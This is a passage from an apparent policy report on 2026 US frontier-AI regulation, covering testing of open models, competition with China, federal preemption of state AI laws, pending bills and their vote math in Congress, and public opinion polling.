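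A narrower rule that exempts some open models from full testing might work. Edwards and Emberson found that between January and May 2026 the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If officials test a closed model in January and find that it can't help anyone make a nerve agent, an open model that scores lower in May is less likely to be able to help, so officials could skip or shorten its test. If the closed model can help, they have about four months to prepare before open models catch up. The gap is only an average and the scores measure general ability, so officials would still need a quick check for models trained heavily on chemistry or biology.

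But American law can't stop a foreign company from publishing a model. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model released in July, came close to the best American ones. If the United States tested only its own open models, users could switch to Chinese models and the danger would remain.

### The race with China

Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). House Speaker Mike Johnson warned the same month that "we will lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate AI. The best version of this argument is about security, because the country with the better model can find flaws in the other's computers first, and a rule that binds only American companies slows only the United States.

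How much a delay matters depends on the size of the American lead. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The four-month gap for open models suggests that the lead may have been shorter in 2026, since many of the best open models are Chinese. A 30-day delay to every American release would cut a seven-month lead to six months, or a four-month lead to three. A 90-day delay would cut a seven-month lead to four months, or a four-month lead to one.

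Pauses between generations of models could do more damage. America's seven-month lead over China equals about 8 points on Epoch's index. If American progress slowed by a third while China kept gaining 14 points a year, the lead would disappear in under two years.

In these sums, a delay in release counts as a delay in ability, which is wrong for national security. The National Security Agency could use a model during the review, so making customers wait would put American businesses behind, but not the government.

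Since August 2023, Chinese companies have needed something close to approval before offering a chatbot to the public, although Trump also said in July that China has "virtually no controls" on AI, as Democracy Now! reported. To offer a chatbot in mainland China, a company usually has to pass a security assessment and register with the country's internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, it has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

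Much of this is political censorship, and the rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or offers only abroad, so they are a poor template for preventing catastrophes. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier under these rules, so requiring a review before release does not necessarily make a country uncompetitive.

Some rules might even protect the American lead. A spy who stole the newest model's weights would erase that seven-month lead at once. Measures that delayed releases by one month would be worthwhile on average if they cut the chance of such a theft by more than about 14 percentage points. That would be a large reduction for a testing law to achieve, and tests alone do not stop thieves. Security requirements could stop them without delaying a release. A law that makes developers hand their weights to an agency, as the Hawley-Blumenthal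 bill could, would give thieves another place to steal them from.

The other threat is copying through distillation, which Amodei argues lets Chinese companies extract abilities from American models (Quartz, 2026). In June, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the largest known attack of this kind. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, releasing American models later would also delay the copies.

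Unclear rules can drive customers away too. In August five Democratic senators warned that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American models made Chinese ones look more predictable, Mint reported. They cited this in arguing for a permanent testing law. Bresnick, an analyst, told Fortune (2026) that price and the freedom to adapt Chinese models mattered more, though he agreed that Trump's "helter-skelter approach" was making things worse.

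Others reject the idea of a race. Max Tegmark argued on Democracy Now! that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose control of it, and the rest of the world will lose too. Sam Altman, whose company is in the race, wrote in September that no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Amodei says testing has to include China to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because China also wants to prevent them.

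If the United States starts delaying releases, the release dates of the next few Chinese models will test the race argument. If American models are delayed by 30 days and comparable Chinese models also arrive about 30 days late, the Chinese developers were probably relying on American releases, and the American lead is intact. If the Chinese models arrive on their old schedule, the public lead has shrunk by a month, as Trump and Johnson feared.

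## Should federal law override state law, and what can Congress pass?

The only American laws written specifically for frontier AI developers come from three states, and Congress could override them. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides state law on the same subject if Congress wants it to, which lawyers call preemption. In early December, AP reported that lawmakers still hadn't agreed on whether federal AI rules should preempt state laws.

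### A ceiling or a floor

A federal ceiling stops states from going further than Congress has. Where a federal standard for car brakes exists, for example, a state can't set a different one. A federal floor overrides only weaker state rules. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, but states can require more.

Suppose Congress gave developers 72 hours to report that they had lost control of a model, while one state allowed 15 days and another only 24 hours. A federal ceiling would override both state deadlines, while a federal floor would override only the 15-day one.

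The best argument for a ceiling is that a developer normally trains one model for the whole country. It can't easily build a safer version just for Illinois, so the state with the strictest rule effectively decides for everyone, including people who can't vote there. An epidemic or a large cyberattack also wouldn't stop at a state border, and federal officials have classified information that state officials lack. Even Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah who opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

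Companies' main argument for preemption is cost. At the same debate, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), complained of online-safety laws that make companies check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions.

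Many of those 131 laws deal with things like deepfakes or hiring software. The three frontier laws largely copy each other, so a developer that complies with one has already done most of the work for the others. The cost argument is therefore much stronger for AI products in general than for frontier safety.

The best argument for a floor is that AI changes faster than Congress can pass laws. If a ceiling turns out to be too low, no state can fix the problem until Congress votes again. States also try out ideas that Congress can later copy. Illinois added outside audits to what California and New York had done, and the federal bills now include audits too. A state attorney general can also enforce a state law when the federal administration would rather not regulate.

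Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to write their own rules. If a company could not obey both a state rule and the federal law, courts would set the state rule aside anyway.

A federal ceiling would be easier to defend if the law were strict and an agency could tighten it quickly. No ceiling Congress has considered so far clearly meets both conditions.

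### From a moratorium to a floor

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. This first big attempt at preemption included no federal safety rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, did much to defeat it, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The vote shows how unpopular this moratorium was, but some of the 99 senators may support preemption in another form.

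Republican leaders then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill but gave up in December 2025, as *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports. By March they hoped to add it to a package of bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state AI laws by executive order. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge those laws. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. The Justice Department created the task force in January. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the worst state laws, but that work was still stalled in the spring, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

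A president can't preempt a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. It could argue that a state law interferes too much with trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the farms were in other states. Developers might do better by arguing that compulsory safety reports violate their freedom of speech.

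No court has yet had to decide whether federal law overrides state AI laws. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a 2024 Colorado law on AI discrimination, but Colorado replaced the law in May before any judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which existing federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

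Political pressure has worked faster than lawsuits. In February the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's frontier AI bill, which resembled California's SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

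On 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a statute. It wrote in a four-page framework that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, decide where data centres go, and choose which AI tools their own agencies buy.

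Representatives Obernolte and Trahan used a similar dividing line in their June draft, the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

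Unions and safety groups objected at once, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. They feared that companies would use it to challenge many other state laws in court. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good.

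The sponsors narrowed the clause in July when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to Capitol Releases, the change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft. On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the clause into a floor, but she has not released the full wording.

| Proposal | Form | State rules that would give way | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Ceiling, with no federal rules | Most rules on AI | 10 years |
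| White House framework, March 2026 | Ceiling | Rules on AI development, and others that "unduly burden" lawful use | Not specified |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Ceiling | Rules that specifically regulate the development of AI models | 3 years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Ceiling | Developers' duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | No end date |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Apparently a ceiling | Rules on certain risks from AI models | Not public |
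| Anthropic's AEGIS draft, October 2026 | Apparently a ceiling | Rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Not public |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Floor | Only rules that protect people less than the federal law does | Not public |

### What one clause would do to state law

The July text, in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would not let any state "adopt or enforce" a law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas listed in the table. This would remove the core of all three state frontier laws. Companies might be able to stop complying with state rules before the federal replacement applies, because the clause has no delayed start, while large developers would get a year to publish their federal safety plans. If the bill became law in January 2027, California could no longer enforce its rules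 on safety plans, and the federal rules wouldn't apply until January 2028.

The word "new" might prevent this gap. If it covers only duties that states create after the federal law passes, SB 53 would remain in force. But then the ban on *enforcing* state laws would matter much less, and the sponsors said in June that they wanted to move these rules to the federal level. A court would probably have to decide which meaning applies.

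The clause also covers more developers than the bill's safety rules do. The federal duties apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but the ban on state rules protects anyone who builds an AI model. A small company whose model could help with a nerve agent, but took only 5.6 × 10^25 operations to train, would have no federal duty to report an incident, and no state could require it to. Only Congress could lower the threshold to close this gap.

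In other ways the clause is narrower than its critics suggest. It does not mention whistleblower protections, so California's would probably remain in force. It also doesn't clearly stop a state from banning the release of dangerous models, as SB 1047 would have done, as long as the developer judges the danger itself and needs nobody's approval. Developers would presumably argue that such a ban can't work without tests and disclosures, which the clause does cover. The clause might end up limiting the paperwork states can require without protecting the industry from the state laws it dislikes most.

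A federal floor would avoid the worst of these problems, because any state duty protects people more than no duty. But it can be hard to judge whether a state rule is "more protective" than a federal one. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours, but only when somebody has been hurt. That deadline would be stricter than a federal 72-hour rule, but the state rule would cover fewer incidents.

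Health privacy law has dealt with this problem for more than 20 years. Federal rules protect medical records but leave "more stringent" state rules in force. The regulations define "more stringent" for particular matters, such as a patient's right to see a record, so a court can compare individual provisions instead of whole laws. Trahan's bill would need a similar definition and someone to apply it. Otherwise each company would decide for itself which state rules it still had to follow.

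### Votes in the new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November, but published margins differ. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues reported at least 259 House seats to 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a 17 November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists 256 to 169 and 55 to 44. It leaves out ten House seats and one Senate seat, so the difference probably comes from races called later.

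On the later figures, if every Democrat voted for a bill, the party would need these Republican votes:

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |

Winning over four Republican senators seems achievable, since Josh Hawley has already co-written a testing bill, but eleven may be necessary. Trump said in September that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies, Rozen reported, which suggested that he would not sign new rules. Senate Democrats could change the rules to end debate with a simple majority, but that would not prevent a veto.

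Preemption is the most obvious thing Congress could offer Trump in return for his signature, because he has wanted it since 2025. But most Democrats resist weakening state laws, and a bill that set only minimum federal standards would give him little of what he asked for. A possible compromise would bar stricter state rules for only the biggest developers and impose strict federal duties on them before the state rules end. It is hard to predict whether Trump would accept those duties or Democrats would accept the limit on state rules.

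Democrats also disagree about who should write the bill. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, but he lost the party's leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't said what he thinks of the idea. Saxena says the Great American AI Act, as a single bill, could have gone to as many as eight House committees. One committee would be quicker, but its members would first have to be chosen and learn the subject.

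The next Congress will start largely from scratch. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the Hawley-Blumenthal and Warner testing bills, and the Sanders-Casar ban expire in early January unless they become law first. The same deadline applies to the eleven bills that cleared the House Science Committee, which Obernolte had hoped to combine for a floor vote in December. The SAFE AI and AEGIS drafts have not been introduced, so the deadline doesn't affect them.

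### What the polls show

Polls give politicians a reason to act on AI, but they don't show what the action should be. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said that AI had been developing "too fast", though AP's story gives neither the full question nor how many people answered it. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that 65% of people in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from earlier in 2026 thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

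Campaigners often say that four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Wiblin repeats this without naming a source in *The Congress that could decide AI*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The figure appears to come from a Gallup survey of about 3,100 adults in April and May 2025. Gallup asked people to choose between keeping rules for "AI safety and data security", even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Overall, 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose faster development. Among Republicans, 79% chose keeping the rules.

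That is a large majority, but the question combined data security with AI safety, so some people may have been thinking about their bank details. It also didn't specify which rules, how much slower, or who would write them. Someone who wants companies to publish safety plans and someone who wants to ban superintelligence could both have chosen the first option. None of these results shows whether voters would support the FRONTIER Act, a 90-day review or federal preemption.

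The election result is just as hard to interpret. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, but data centres raise worries about electricity bills, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. Wiblin, who wants much stricter rules, guesses that AI was only the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash against Republicans.

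A better poll would describe two real bills, including their costs, and ask people to choose between them. It could also ask whether their own state should be allowed to go further than Congress.

### What could attract both parties

Limits on selling advanced chips to China probably have the widest support. Jeffries and the current Speaker, Mike Johnson, both backed adding them to this year's defence bill. Wiblin expects similar support for making companies protect model weights from Chinese spies. Neither measure would require companies to test whether a model is safe to release.

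Wiblin also sees signs of very large majorities for incident reports, whistleblower protection and kill switches, but is less sure of these. The evidence so far is mostly who has sponsored the bills. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, has sponsored bills on incident reports and kill switches, and he co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats. The caucus has more than two dozen members from both parties. That is encouraging for its supporters but far short of 290 votes.

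Compulsory government testing has Republican supporters too, including Hawley, but a power to block releases would be harder to pass. Congress has passed popular, narrow AI bills before. As of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) showed only one enacted law in its list of selected AI legislation, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which deals with intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes. The House passed it 409 to 2.

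Congress can also attach AI measures to bills that a president finds hard to reject. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days. More money for CAISI would fit such a bill well, because it would support testing whether that testing stays voluntary or becomes compulsory. Opponents of state laws can use the same route, as they tried to in 2025.

Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. A committee could make OpenAI's managers explain under oath why they let the suspicious test run continue in June. It could also ask officials whether any developer has refused the voluntary framework.

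State legislatures may well act before Congress turns any of this into law. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. If those states copy SB 53, companies will have little new to object to. If each state writes a different law, the case for a single national rule will get stronger, but more states will have their own laws to defend.
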